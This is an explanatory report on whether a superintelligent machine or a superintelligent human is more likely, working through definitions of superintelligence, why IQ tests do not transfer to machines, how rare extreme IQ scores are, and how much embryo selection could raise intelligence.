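# Is a Superintelligent Computer More Likely Than a Superintelligent Human?

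## What counts as a superintelligent person or machine

A superintelligence is an individual mind, human or machine, that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual fields. No known person or machine fits that description. Most writers use the word for computers, but the definition also covers humans, so it makes sense to ask which kind is more likely to appear.

One intuition is that a superintelligent human is more likely. Geniuses exist, and a person somewhat beyond any genius so far looks like a modest extrapolation, while a general machine intelligence far above the best people would have no precedent. The opposing intuition is that a superintelligent machine is more likely, because engineers can redesign and enlarge a machine, which parents cannot do with a child.

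In August 1962 B. V. Bowden said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains "by the usual method". The statistician I. J. Good (1965) quoted and answered him in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good agreed that a machine of merely ordinary ability would be a waste of money, but he thought it "fairly probable" that, if engineers could build one at all, twice the money would buy a machine far above any human. The factor of two is a guess, but the argument still has force because spending more does buy a more powerful machine, while nobody has found a way to double a child's intelligence by spending twice as much on a pregnancy.

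In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) calls a method of producing intelligence "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Computer programs and learning algorithms are probably extendible. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible, since having better sex does not produce genius children, although he allows that genetic engineering might change that. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI theorist Marcus Hutter (2012) is more doubtful about biology. He thinks physical and biological limits probably rule out runaway growth of intelligence through drugs or genetic engineering. But one extraordinarily clever person could exist without runaway growth.

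### Three definitions

Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine", one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, dropped the restriction to machines. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. This could be a digital computer, a network of computers or a culture of brain tissue. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community, although both do things that no individual can. He argued that they are not intellects and are bad at much that a single brain does well; for example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

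Chalmers defines three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as the average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", which he also calls superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. We presumably could not follow the intellectual work of an AI++, just as a mouse cannot follow ours. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is less demanding and requires only a large lead over the best people.

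John von Neumann, the mathematician who did founding work in game theory and computer design, is the usual example of a person at the extreme of human ability, but he meets none of these definitions. Good's definition covers only machines, and even if it covered people, it would exclude von Neumann because he did not far surpass Einstein at physics or Gödel at logic. Bostrom's would also require him to have been much better than the best statesmen at handling people and much wiser than his wisest contemporaries, which is more than his admirers claim. On Chalmers's scale, von Neumann at most helps to set the level that an AI+ must exceed.

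As worded, all three definitions could rule out a superintelligent human. If the standard is whoever the best human is, a person who exceeded it would become the new standard. Chalmers avoids this problem by fixing the baseline at current human standards. By that baseline, a superintelligent person is someone who far exceeds the best people who have lived so far. Chalmers also stipulates that a person whose cognitive system includes nonbiological parts, such as brain implants, counts as artificial. It is simplest to count people with purely biological enhancements, for instance from gene editing, as human.

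### IQ and the vocabulary of chance

Human intelligence at least has a numerical measure, IQ, which is based on rank. Test makers give the test to a sample of the public, rank the raw scores, and assign each rank the value it would have on a bell curve centred on 100. Someone who outscores 84 percent of the sample gets 115, and someone who outscores about 98 percent gets 130. Fifteen points is one standard deviation (SD), the usual unit of spread in a population. About two-thirds of people fall within one SD of the average, which means an IQ between 85 and 115.

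The bell shape therefore comes from the conversion and is not evidence of how minds work. Unlike a gap of 15 centimetres, a gap of 15 points is not a fixed amount of anything.

Rarity alone does not give the chance that an event will happen. For that, forecasters need some further terms:

- A base rate is how often an event has occurred among comparable past cases. If 10 of the last 40 maiden flights of new rockets had failed, the base rate of failure would be one in four.
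- A reference class is the set of past cases that the forecaster chose as comparable. Count all rocket launches instead of maiden flights, and the same new rocket looks much safer.
- A trial is one occasion on which the event could have occurred. In the rocket example, each launch is a trial.

For a superintelligent human, the natural trial is a birth, and there are more than a hundred million a year. There is no equally obvious trial for machines. It could be a year of research or a newly trained model, and the choice can change the answer a good deal.

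### Why IQ cannot measure both

We can't use IQ to measure how far a person or a machine is from superintelligence, because IQ tests can't rank even people above a certain score. A test tried on 2,000 people can identify at most the top one in 2,000, which is an IQ of about 149 on the bell curve. Higher scores can be extrapolated from the curve, but they aren't based on anyone's actual rank. An IQ of 250 would be so rare that we wouldn't expect to find one among all the people who have ever lived.

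Intelligence tests have no norms for machines. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, describe a program that did rather well on IQ tests in 2003, eight years before the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed that Watson, the IBM program that had just won *Jeopardy!*, should take a battery of intelligence tests. Detterman doubted that anyone would take up the challenge soon. The 2003 program was an undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester, with about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words. It could continue number series by checking for arithmetic progressions, squares, Fibonacci sequences and so on, and it could find a prefix or suffix to complete a set of words. The researchers gave it a random guesser's score for the types of question it could not attempt, and it still beat the human average of 100 on some of the tests.

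Nobody concluded that the program was as clever as an average adult. A person's score is informative because abilities are correlated in people. Someone who is good at continuing number series tends to be good at other mental tasks, and psychologists call the factor behind these correlations *g*. A short test can therefore predict how well a person will do on many other tasks. But correlations require a population, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo observe that machines do not form one. They call the notion of an average machine ridiculous. Applying the human correlations to machines does not help either. Skill at number series correlates strongly with *g* in people, yet a student's script had that skill. Meanwhile, websites in 2012 were keeping programs out by asking visitors to read distorted letters, a task that presumably has very little to do with *g*.

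Chatbots are a harder case than the script because they can do many things besides the test. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) cite a 2024 result by Wasilewski and Jablonski as evidence that language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but they deny that this establishes human-level general intelligence. Besold and Hernández-Orallo note that people have given directly opposed answers to whether human intelligence tests are valid for machines. The sceptics seem to be right, at least about what the score means. Evidence that a chatbot is broadly able would come from watching it do many kinds of work, and once we have that evidence, the IQ score adds almost nothing.

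### The case against ranking all minds on one line

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection applies to any universal score of intelligence, not only IQ. To build such a score, someone would have to list the types of cognitive task, decide how much each type matters, measure a system on all of them, and combine the results. Every step involves arbitrary choices, so a system might score 3.56 under one model and quite differently under another that is just as plausible. Chilson and Schwitzgebel treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are enormously many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to sort and weight them, so a single number leaves out most of what we wanted to know.

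The ranking would still hold if one underlying ability determined performance in every domain. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that even people have such an ability. This is the most contestable step in their argument because, as Chalmers notes, many intelligence researchers accept that people do have one, known as *g*. But their conclusion about machines does not depend on this step, since *g* could exist in humans but not in a system with a different architecture.

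They expect AI to have "strange intelligence", which is superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and which may mix remarkable insight with errors few people would make, even within one domain. For example, an image classifier might confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. On their view, this error shows a blind spot, which humans also have (optical illusions, for instance), though it would show that the classifier was far below us if intelligence lay on a single line. Their view also implies that one brilliant performance does not show that a system is brilliant in general.

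All this is a good reason to distrust claims like "this model is smarter than a graduate student", but it is a much weaker objection to the idea of superintelligence. Suppose a machine scores 9 out of 10 in mathematics and 3 in persuasion, while a person scores 6 in both. Which of them is more intelligent depends entirely on how much weight each field gets. If the machine scores 9 and 8 instead, it comes out ahead however the fields are weighted. To say that a machine is better than the best human in every field, we have to compare performances within each field, but we don't have to decide how much each field matters relative to the others.

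The physician John Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, draws this as a wheel with 20 domains around the rim and a circle for human performance. His hypothetical superintelligence lies outside the circle in 17 domains. A "savant" lies outside it in two. (Sotos's circle stands for a human. For the stricter definitions it has to stand for the best human in each domain.)

The word "nearly" leaves some of the problem unsolved. A critic could put so much weight on the three remaining domains that Sotos's superintelligence came out behind. But if all the leads and deficits were the same size, those three domains would need more than half of the total weight, and it is hard to imagine anyone defending that. The list of fields also reflects what humans care about. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to this kind of anthropocentrism, which would be a defect in a general theory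 of intelligence. But a human list is the right one for asking whether some mind will outdo people at their own intellectual work.

Other philosophers have also tried to do without the single scale. Chalmers restates his argument for an intelligence explosion in terms of particular capacities, such as programming ability, which might grow and lead others to grow too. Shanahan (2012) uses "AI+" in a sense that makes "less appeal to a notional scale of intelligence".

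Chilson and Schwitzgebel also think that a system with superhuman strengths and lasting weaknesses is much more likely than one that beats us at virtually every intellectual task, because our architecture and the machine's will continue to differ. The toy example does not address this forecast. If they are right, the threshold is harder to reach than it looks. Its meaning is still clear enough, though, and a machine with only a few lasting weaknesses could pass it.

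### The two thresholds

A machine counts as superintelligent if, in nearly every intellectual field, it performs far better than the best human in that field. "Far better" is hard to define. Chalmers warns that an argument about growing intelligence can succeed on one measure and fail on a rescaled version of it, such as a logarithmic one, and the size of a gap in points also depends on the scale. It is safer to look at results, such as whether the human champion ever wins a game against the machine or whether the machine regularly solves problems that specialists could not solve, although some cases will still be borderline.

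For people, the threshold is a nominal IQ of 250, ten standard deviations above the average, used as a stand-in for superintelligence. No test could confirm such a score, and the threshold's only advantage is that we can calculate how rare such a person would be.

The machine threshold excludes much that might matter more in practice. A narrow superhuman system, which beats every human in one field or a few, does not count. A machine that led in half of all fields would not count either, though it might transform the economy. Speed or numbers alone are also not enough. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* describes other forms of superintelligence that Bostrom has considered, including a team of Einstein-level geniuses and a mind that arrives at general relativity within an hour. The team does not count because it is not an individual mind. The fast mind is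 harder to classify, but a machine that did Einstein's work sooner would not have exceeded it in quality, and Chalmers likewise treats speed as separate from intelligence. Consciousness is not part of the threshold, and Bostrom leaves open whether a superintelligence would have any experiences.

The ten-SD stand-in leaves out even more. Bostrom's definition requires wisdom, social skill and scientific creativity, but the stand-in doesn't cover the first two and doesn't directly cover the third. Nobody knows what a person at that rank could do. They might fall well short of superintelligence or easily exceed it, so the two thresholds may not be equally high. Ten is also an arbitrary choice, and anyone who finds it too strict can redo the calculation with eight.

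The estimate starts with people, because the arithmetic is easiest there. It begins with how rare a ten-SD person would be if nobody interfered with heredity, then adds what embryo selection and gene editing could contribute. The estimate for a machine needs a starting probability for something that has never happened. Good listed this problem among the main difficulties of his subject when he wrote about how a machine might recall information. The report then considers the analogies people draw from human outliers. These are easy to confuse, because some bear on what is possible, some on what is probable, and others only on what high intelligence achieves. Finally, the report uses the record of machines crossing the human range, from a beginner to the best person alive, to correct the starting probability, and then compares the machine's chance with the human's.

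## How rare an exceptional human is

Under a bell curve with an SD of 15, about 1 person in 32,000 has an IQ of 160 or more. About 1 in a billion reaches 190, and about 1 in 10²³ reaches the ten-SD stand-in. The table includes the levels in between and shows how many people we would expect at each level among the 8 billion now alive.

| IQ at or above | SDs above average | One person in | Expected among 8 billion |
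|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2 | 44 | 180 million |
| 145 | 3 | 740 | 11 million |
| 160 | 4 | 32,000 | 250,000 |
| 175 | 5 | 3.5 million | 2,300 |
| 190 | 6 | 1 billion | 8 |
| 205 | 7 | 780 billion | 0.01 |
| 220 | 8 | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 0.000005 |
| 250 | 10 | 1.3 × 10²³ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The last row is easy to check by hand. The height of the standard bell curve at a point z SDs above the average is 0.399 × e^(−z²/2). Far from the average, the share of people beyond that point is roughly the height divided by z. For z = 10, the exponential is e⁻⁵⁰, or 1.93 × 10⁻²². Multiplying by 0.399 and dividing by 10 gives a share of about 7.7 × 10⁻²⁴, or 1 person in 1.3 × 10²³.

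Because z is squared in the exponent, each 15-point step up the scale increases rarity by a larger factor than the one before. A person at 160 is about 43 times rarer than one at 145, and a person at 205 is about 770 times rarer than one at 190.

At 130 million births a year, the average wait for the birth of someone ten SDs above the mean would be about 10¹⁵ years, some 70,000 times the age of the universe. At eight SDs, the wait would be about 12 million years. Both waits are so long that the choice of threshold hardly changes the practical answer.

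### The highest score to expect

We can estimate the top score in a population as the score that just one person should exceed. For 8 billion people, 1/8,000,000,000 of the normal curve lies above that score, which puts it 6.33 standard deviations above the average, at an IQ of about 195.

The average top score is slightly higher than this. In about 37 percent of populations of this size nobody would reach 195, but in others the best person would pass it by several points. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives an exact formula, which for the highest of n people reduces to

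n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the curve at x, and Φ(x) is the share of people below x. The formula weights each possible score by the chance that one of the n people has it while the other n − 1 all fall below it. The integral has no simple solution, so a computer has to evaluate it numerically. In *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, the essayist Gwern gets 6.447 SDs for 10 billion people, which is an IQ of 196.7. For 8 billion people, the top IQ would average about 196 and typically vary by about 3 points either way from one population of that size to another.

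PRB, a population research organisation, estimates in *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* that about 117 billion people had been born by 2022. There are no demographic data for more than 99 percent of human existence, so PRB's demographers assumed population sizes and birth rates for each period and added up the results. They think the total may be somewhat too low.

An error there would make little difference. With 117 billion people, we would expect one person to exceed a score of about 201, and the average top score is about 202. That population is nearly fifteen times the number of people alive now, but it raises the score by only 6 points. In this range, doubling the population adds about 1.5 points. Reaching 250 through population size alone would require doubling the present population about 44 times.

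Even then, the top scorer might not be a superintelligence, because a superintelligence has to lead in nearly all fields. Gwern points out that when two traits are imperfectly correlated, the person who is best at one is rarely the best at the other, and that this overlap becomes less likely as the population grows. The person with the world's highest IQ is probably not the world's best mathematician, let alone its best novelist as well.

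### How often someone sets a new record

Suppose that each person's intelligence is an independent draw from the same distribution. Then the nth person born has a 1/n chance of being the most intelligent so far, because each of the first n people is equally likely to be the most intelligent of them. The physicist Krug emphasises in *Records in a changing world* that this holds whatever the distribution looks like. The 1/n rule therefore doesn't depend on a bell curve, unlike everything calculated above.

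For a whole year, the chance of a new record is that year's births divided by all births so far. With about 130 million births and 117 billion people before them, it is about 1 in 900. (PRB's projection for 2022 to 2035 averages 135 million births a year, which makes little difference.)

"Once in 900 years" is only the present rate, though, and it falls as more people are born. The chance that today's record still stands after more births is 117 billion divided by the new total of people ever born. This gives a 10 percent chance of a new record within a century, an even chance within 900 years, and a 1-in-11 chance of no new record for 9,000 years. Very long waits are likely enough that the average wait is infinite, as Krug shows.

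By the same rule, the expected number of records so far is the natural logarithm of n plus 0.577. For 117 billion births this is about 26, counting the first human as a record. About 7 percent of everyone ever born is alive today, so there is about a 7 percent chance that the present record-holder is alive.

A new record-holder would not be far ahead of the previous one. The margin depends on the shape of the curve, but a bell curve falls so steeply beyond 200 that the average lead would be about 2 points. If the record were 202, fewer than 1 in 100 of the people who broke it would beat it by 10 points or more.

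This argument is weak because it assumes a single, unchanging distribution. Krug describes how a researcher named Yang tried to explain why Olympic records fall so often. Yang assumed that the population each Games draws on grows by about 8 percent every four years. This growth raised the record rate, but not nearly enough. Later researchers assumed that the athletes themselves improve over time, and in that model the chance of a new record settles at a constant level instead of falling towards zero. If people's minds have improved too, records of intelligence should come more often than once in 900 years. The twentieth-century rise in test scores, discussed below, gives some idea of how much more often.

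### Why counts in the tail are fragile

*Software pioneer says general superhuman artificial intelligence is very unlikely*, published by Mind Matters, quotes an essay by François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras. Chollet refers to "the roughly 50,000 humans alive today" with IQs of 170 or higher and argues that such scores do not bring matching achievements.

Chollet's count fits a test with an SD of 16, which some IQ tests have used. On that scale, 170 is 4.375 SDs above the average, and about 1 person in 165,000 reaches it. The world had about 7.5 billion people when he wrote in 2017, so about 45,000 of them would have reached 170. With the usual SD of 15, 170 is 4.67 SDs above the average, and the count falls by a factor of four to about 11,500, or about 12,000 with today's population. On a test with an SD of 24, which also exists, about 13 million people would have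 reached 170 in 2017.

Two papers on the same sample of very high scorers give different IQs for the same rank. *A genome-wide analysis of putative functional and exonic variation* describes the group as the top 0.0003 of the population, with IQs above 170. *Fine mapping genetic associations between the HLA region and extremely high intelligence* also describes it as the top 0.0003, but gives the IQ as "> 147". On a scale with a standard deviation (SD) of 15, the top 3 people in 10,000 have IQs above about 151. The rank is the meaningful part of both descriptions, because an IQ this high is nearly useless without a stated SD.

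Increasing the SD from 15 to 16 makes scores above 250 about 450 times more common, but raises the expected top score among 8 billion people only from 195 to 201.

### What we know about the real upper tail

Direct evidence runs out well before an IQ of 190. One of the best surveys of a whole population took place in Scotland on 4 June 1947. According to *Childhood intelligence in relation to major causes of death*, 70,805 children, about 94 percent of those born in 1936 and registered at a Scottish school, sat the same 45-minute test. The maximum score was 76, so the test could not measure ability above that level. Even without that limit, a sample of this size would support IQ scores only up to about 163.

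Sweden tested far more people. *Thinking positively* (Shakeshaft, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2015) used the records of 3 million 18-year-old men whom the army had assessed for conscription, which is enough to rank people up to an IQ of about 175. But the army recorded general ability on a nine-level scale, and 5 percent of the men were in the top level, so everyone with an IQ above about 125 has the same score.

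Psychologists can raise the ceiling on scores by giving gifted children a test meant for older pupils. *History and Development of Above-Level Testing of the Gifted* (Warne, 2012) lists better separation of high scorers and better reliability among the usual reasons for doing this. The method helps distinguish gifted children from one another, but it can't show how many people in a billion would score as high.

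Measurement error is another problem. Someone with an extremely high score probably had some luck on the day and would, on average, score lower on a second test, an effect called regression to the mean. If a test has a reliability of 0.9, the expected true score of someone who gets 160 is 100 + 0.9 × 60, or 154. With a reliability of 0.8, it is 148. Shakeshaft and colleagues quote reliabilities between 0.70 and 0.91 for the Swedish tests.

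This means the highest scorer is probably less able than their score suggests, though it doesn't change how rare a given level of ability is. If someone had the world's top score of 196 on a test with a reliability of 0.9, our best guess at their true score would be about 186. A typical error on such a test is nearly 5 points, so we wouldn't notice a new record-holder with a 2-point lead.

#### Is there an excess of very high scorers?

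Some psychologists and teachers of gifted children have long believed that there are more very high scorers than the bell curve predicts. If they are right, the arithmetic above could be wrong by an enormous factor. For example, a Student's t curve with ten degrees of freedom, scaled to the same average and SD as the normal curve, has slightly fatter tails. It puts 2.5 percent of people above 130, against 2.3 percent for the normal curve, and researchers could not tell the two curves apart with a sample of a few hundred people. But it predicts about 19 times as many people above 160 as the normal curve does, and more than 2,000 people alive today above 250.

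Warne, Godwin and Smith (2013), in *Are There More Gifted People Than Would Be Expected*, looked for the excess in ten large representative datasets and found little support for it. Most had about as many gifted people as a normal distribution predicts, or fewer. This is good evidence about the range in which schools usually call a child gifted, from an IQ of about 130 up, but weak evidence about the one-in-a-billion level, because two curves that agree at 130 can differ enormously there.

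A better argument against the fat-tailed curve is that it implies that about 33,000 people in history have had IQs above 250. If an IQ of 250 meant anything like superintelligence, somebody should have noticed. The argument is not conclusive, because most people in the past died young or never learned to read. PRB thinks life expectancy at birth was only about 10 years for most of human history. But more than 2,000 of the 33,000 would be alive now, many of them well educated, and nobody has identified one.

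IQ scores come from ranks, so a test that ranked everyone alive would give the best person about 195, however able that person was. A "fat tail" must therefore describe underlying ability, for which nobody has a fixed unit. Genetics still gives a reason to expect ability to be roughly normally distributed. When very many genes each add or subtract a little, their total follows a bell curve, for the same reason that the number of heads in a thousand coin tosses does.

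That reasoning would fail if a few rare genes had large effects at the top, or if genius came from unusual combinations of genes whose joint effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects. The bottom of the distribution does depart from the bell curve in this way. Shakeshaft and colleagues note that rare mutations that the parents do not carry appear to be a major cause of severe intellectual disability. The brothers and sisters of severely disabled people have an average IQ near 100, while those of mildly disabled people average about 85, as we would expect if mild disability were the low end of ordinary inherited variation.

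Shakeshaft and colleagues found no such break at the top. They compared the highest-scoring 5 percent of Swedish conscripts with their twins and other brothers, and concluded that the same genetic and environmental factors explain high intelligence and the normal range. *A genome-wide analysis of putative functional and exonic variation* went further up the scale, comparing 1,409 people from the top 0.03 percent with 3,253 ordinary controls to look for variants that alter proteins. No single variant had a reproducible link with extremely high intelligence. Among the variants with the most suggestive links, the high scorers had fewer rare ones than chance would predict.

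So there is no sign of "genes for genius" up to a rarity of about 1 person in 3,000. A mutation that occurred once in a billion births would not show up in a study of 1,409 people, and if it had a large effect, it could produce a person far more extreme than the bell curve predicts. This can't be ruled out, but the known rare variants with large effects are mostly harmful, and there is no evidence of a beneficial one with so large an effect.

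If anything, the ordinary data suggest that the normal curve slightly overestimates how many people have very high scores. In two Scottish surveys of 11-year-olds, scores varied less above the average than below it. If the upper half followed a curve with an SD of 14 instead of 15, for example, the expected top score among 8 billion people would fall from 195 to about 189.

#### The rise in scores

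In 1932 and 1947 the Scottish Council for Research in Education gave the same test to nearly every 11-year-old in the country. According to *Lead Poisoning and Intelligence*, the organisers feared that intelligence was falling because cleverer people were having fewer children. The average score instead rose by 2.284 raw points (not IQ points), according to *Brain structural differences between 73- and 92-year olds matched for childhood intelligence*. This was an early case of the Flynn effect, named after James Flynn, who observed that each generation does better than the last on the same test. American data on the top 5 percent of scorers suggest that the upper tail has risen about as fast as the middle.

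Test makers reset the average to 100 whenever they revise a test, which hides the rise in IQ scores. A common estimate of the rise against fixed norms is 3 points a decade, which would be 30 points over the twentieth century. If the whole curve shifted up by 30 points, the top score among 8 billion people would move from 195 to 225 on the old norms. A score of 250 on those norms would then be only eight SDs above the new average.

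General intelligence is unlikely to have risen by that much, because the average person in 1900 would then have had an IQ of 70 by the standards of 2000, around the usual cut-off for intellectual disability. Much of the gain is probably in skills that help with the tests. Counting the whole gain as a rise in intelligence gives a generous upper estimate of about 1 in 200,000 for the chance that anyone alive is above 250 on the old norms.

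The effect on the record rule is more important. Better health and schooling may have given recent generations such an advantage that earlier ones hardly compete. By PRB's figures, about 12.5 billion people were born between 1900 and 2022. If only people born since 1900 are serious contenders, then at 130 million births a year the present rate is one new record about every 96 years, which may well be closer to the truth than once in 900 years.

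The next table puts the possible corrections to the bell curve side by side.

| Assumption | Score that 1 in 8 billion exceeds | IQ of 250 or more, one person in |
|---|---|---|
| Normal curve, SD of 15 | 195 | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Upper tail with an SD of 14 | 189 | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| SD of 16 | 201 | 3 × 10²⁰ |
| Whole curve 30 points higher | 225 | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ |
| Fat-tailed curve (Student's t) | about 430 | 3.5 million |

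Assuming a fat tail is the only correction that makes a ten-SD person likely, and it has the least support. The other corrections change the odds by factors of hundreds or millions, but the odds started so low that a natural ten-SD birth is still very unlikely.

### What the base rate measures

There are thus two base rates for natural births, and they are easy to confuse. The record rule applies to the next person slightly more intelligent than everyone so far, who may well be born within a few centuries. The ten-SD calculation is for someone about 50 points above the best person we would expect in all of history. Anyone who infers from the existence of geniuses that a superintelligent person can't be far off is using the first rate where the second applies.

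Both rates also rest on the assumption that parents do not select embryos or edit genes for intelligence. If parents began to do so, their children's intelligence would follow a different distribution, and the 117 billion earlier births would be a poor guide to how intelligent those children might be.

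## How far selection and gene editing could raise human intelligence

Selecting embryos or editing genes could raise average intelligence, making it less rare for someone to have an IQ of 250 on today's norms, which is ten standard deviations above the current average. One round of choosing among ten embryos could add at most about 11.5 points. If every child gained that much, an IQ of 250 would become about 1,700 times as common, but still only 1 person in 8 × 10¹⁹ would reach it. If repeated rounds raised the average by 150 points, half of the children would reach 250.

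The chance of a superintelligent human depends on how much helpful variation human DNA contains and whether anyone can combine enough of it in one person.

### Hsu's 100 standard deviations

*On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, by the physicist Stephen Hsu (2014), contains the best-known argument that human genetic variation is ample. Hsu argued that a person with the right combination of variants, all of which already exist in the world's population, would be far more intelligent than anyone yet born.

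Hsu assumes that intelligence depends on a large number N of variants, perhaps 10,000, and that their small effects simply add up. The number of favourable variants varies from person to person by roughly √N, or 100, so someone with 100 more than average is about one SD above average in intelligence. Von Neumann, whom Hsu places at perhaps six SDs, would have had about 600 extra. A person with all 10,000 would be about 100 SDs above average. In *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming*, an article for general readers in Nautilus, Hsu translated this into more than 1,000 IQ points, though he doubted that IQ scores mean anything that far up.

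There is good evidence that thousands of variants affect intelligence. As Hsu explains in Nautilus, if only a few genes controlled it, each would shift IQ by about 15 points, but a study of more than 100,000 people had found no variant that shifted it by even one point. The evidence for the figure of 10,000 is much weaker. Hsu and his colleagues compared the DNA of several thousand people in pairs and estimated that the number of genetic differences grew by about 40 for each SD of difference in ability. But two people in the sample typically differed at about 261,000 sites, give or take 1,500. Even after averaging over many pairs, the noise was 50 to 100 differences, which is more than the signal. However, the total possible gain depends only on the square root of the number of variants, so if the true number were 2,500, the gain would fall from 100 SDs to 50.

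The figure of 100 SDs is too high even on Hsu's own assumptions. In his worked example, the unfavourable variants have a frequency of 10 percent, so an average person already has 9,000 of the 10,000 favourable variants and can gain only 1,000 more. One SD in that example is about 32 variants, which puts the perfect genome about 31 SDs above the average. Hsu mentions that he leaves variant frequencies out of the 100-SD calculation for simplicity. IQ also varies because of upbringing and luck. If genes account for half of the variance, one genetic SD is worth 10.6 IQ points instead of 15, so 31 genetic SDs equal about 22 SDs of IQ. The total would be lower still if the variants had effects of unequal size. But 22 SDs is more than twice what the ten-SD stand-in requires.

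#### What breeders have done

Breeders have already pushed other traits far beyond their natural range. Hsu cites a maize experiment that began in the late nineteenth century and has run for more than 100 generations. The strains bred for high and low oil content now differ by about 32 times the original population's standard deviation. Wild chickens lay roughly one egg a month, while farm hens lay almost one a day, and Hsu thinks probably no wild hen ever laid that often. Broiler chickens, which are raised for meat, have more than quadrupled in size since 1957, according to Nautilus.

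This is good evidence about what is possible. Nobody could have estimated the size of a modern broiler from the largest chicken of 1957, and the rarity of a ten-SD person in nature is equally poor evidence that selection could not produce one. It is weaker evidence about how far selection could raise intelligence. The 32 SDs are the gap between two strains bred in opposite directions, so the high-oil strain moved only part of that distance. Broilers' growth has also caused lameness and heart failure. And the analogy is not evidence that anyone will carry out such a programme on people.

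### What one round of embryo selection adds

In IVF (in vitro fertilisation), a clinic fertilises several eggs in the laboratory and usually transfers one embryo to the womb. A laboratory can read the DNA of a few cells from each embryo and calculate a polygenic score, which predicts a trait from many genetic variants, each with a small effect. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score.

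The average gain over a random choice is

gain = e(n) × σ

Here σ is the SD of the predicted differences among siblings, in IQ points, and e(n) is how many SDs above average we expect the best of n embryos to be. It equals 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten and 3.24 for a thousand. We used the same quantity to find the top IQ among 8 billion people.

*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) uses a σ of 7.5 points. The same figure follows if additive genetic effects account for half of the variance in IQ and a score predicts those effects perfectly. The total variance is 15², or 225, so the genetic part is 112.5. Children of the same parents show only half the population's genetic variance, which leaves 56.25, and the square root of that is 7.5. The best of two embryos is then 4.2 points above average, the best of ten 11.5 points, and the best of a thousand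 24.3 points.

Selecting from a thousand embryos instead of ten only about doubles the gain. For an average couple to gain 150 IQ points in a single round, they would need an embryo 20 sibling SDs above the average for their embryos, which is about 1 embryo in 4 × 10⁸⁸. Hsu's forecast in Nautilus that choosing among ten or so embryos could add 15 or more points is optimistic, because it requires a perfect polygenic score and genes that account for about 85 percent of the variance in IQ.

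### What companies claim and what siblings show

Several companies already sell this service. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports that the startup Herasight entered the market in 2025 with an IQ predictor. Selecting embryos with it supposedly adds 6 to 9 IQ points, with a gain of 6 for a couple who have five embryos. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, declares conflicts of interest. Herasight says it can work from the parents' DNA and data from a chromosome test that IVF patients already get, so clinics need no special laboratory.

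In September 2026, a rival company, Nucleus Genomics, claimed a gap of 14.3 IQ points between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos, according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026). Parents who skip the test get a random embryo, not the worst one. The company's own whitepaper puts the gain over an average embryo at half the gap, about 7 points with ten embryos and 5 with five. In The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev had already objected to comparing the best embryo with the worst, because no parent faces that choice.

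Independent researchers mostly report weaker scores. A score can predict well among strangers for reasons that don't help in choosing between a couple's embryos. If children from rich families do better on tests and also happen to share certain genetic variants, the score will partly measure family wealth. That part of the prediction cannot distinguish between embryos that would grow up in the same family, so researchers test scores on siblings.

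*Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs* cites scores that explain up to 11 percent of the variance in cognitive ability among unrelated people. Its own comparison of siblings attributes about half of the predictive power to differences between families. *Family income and polygenic scores are independently but not interactively associated*, a study of 5,549 children aged 9 and 10, also finds that differences between families account for most of the association between scores and cognition.

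In The Infinitesimal, Gusev simulates choosing the best of ten embryos by polygenic score. He finds a gain of about 3.5 IQ points with the published score, which he takes to explain 4.9 percent of the variance in intelligence. The gain rises to about 6 points if a score explains 14 percent, an estimate from a large study of siblings that he treats as the most any score of the usual kind could explain. Karavani and colleagues had estimated about 3 points for ten embryos in 2019.

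The formula converts these accuracies into gains that can be compared. The Herasight figures are calculated backwards from the claim of a 6-point gain with five embryos. The last column shows how many rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos would add 150 points if the gain per round never shrank.

| Estimate | Variance explained | σ | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Rounds for 150 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
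| Perfect score, Shulman and Bostrom | 50% | 7.5 | 8.7 | 11.5 | 13 |
| Herasight's claim, 2025 | about 24% | 5.2 | 6.0 | 7.9 | 19 |
| Nucleus's claim, 2026 | 19% | 4.6 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 21 |
| Ceiling in The Infinitesimal | 14% | 4.0 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 25 |
| Published score in The Infinitesimal | 4.9% | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 42 |

Everyone in this dispute accepts the formula, which turns Nucleus's 19 percent into the company's claimed gain of about 7 points. They disagree about how accurate the scores are, partly because they treat a noisy test differently. Freedom Bunker explains that the 19 percent refers to underlying ability, after a correction for the unreliability of the short reasoning test that the UK Biobank gave its volunteers. Gusev's 14 percent appears to have no such correction. If the test's reliability were 0.6, for example, the correction would raise his ceiling to 23 percent, or about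 8 points for the best of ten. The correction is fair in principle, because parents are paying for ability, not luck on one test. A gain of 7 points is therefore possible, but only if Nucleus's scores are close to as accurate as such scores can be.

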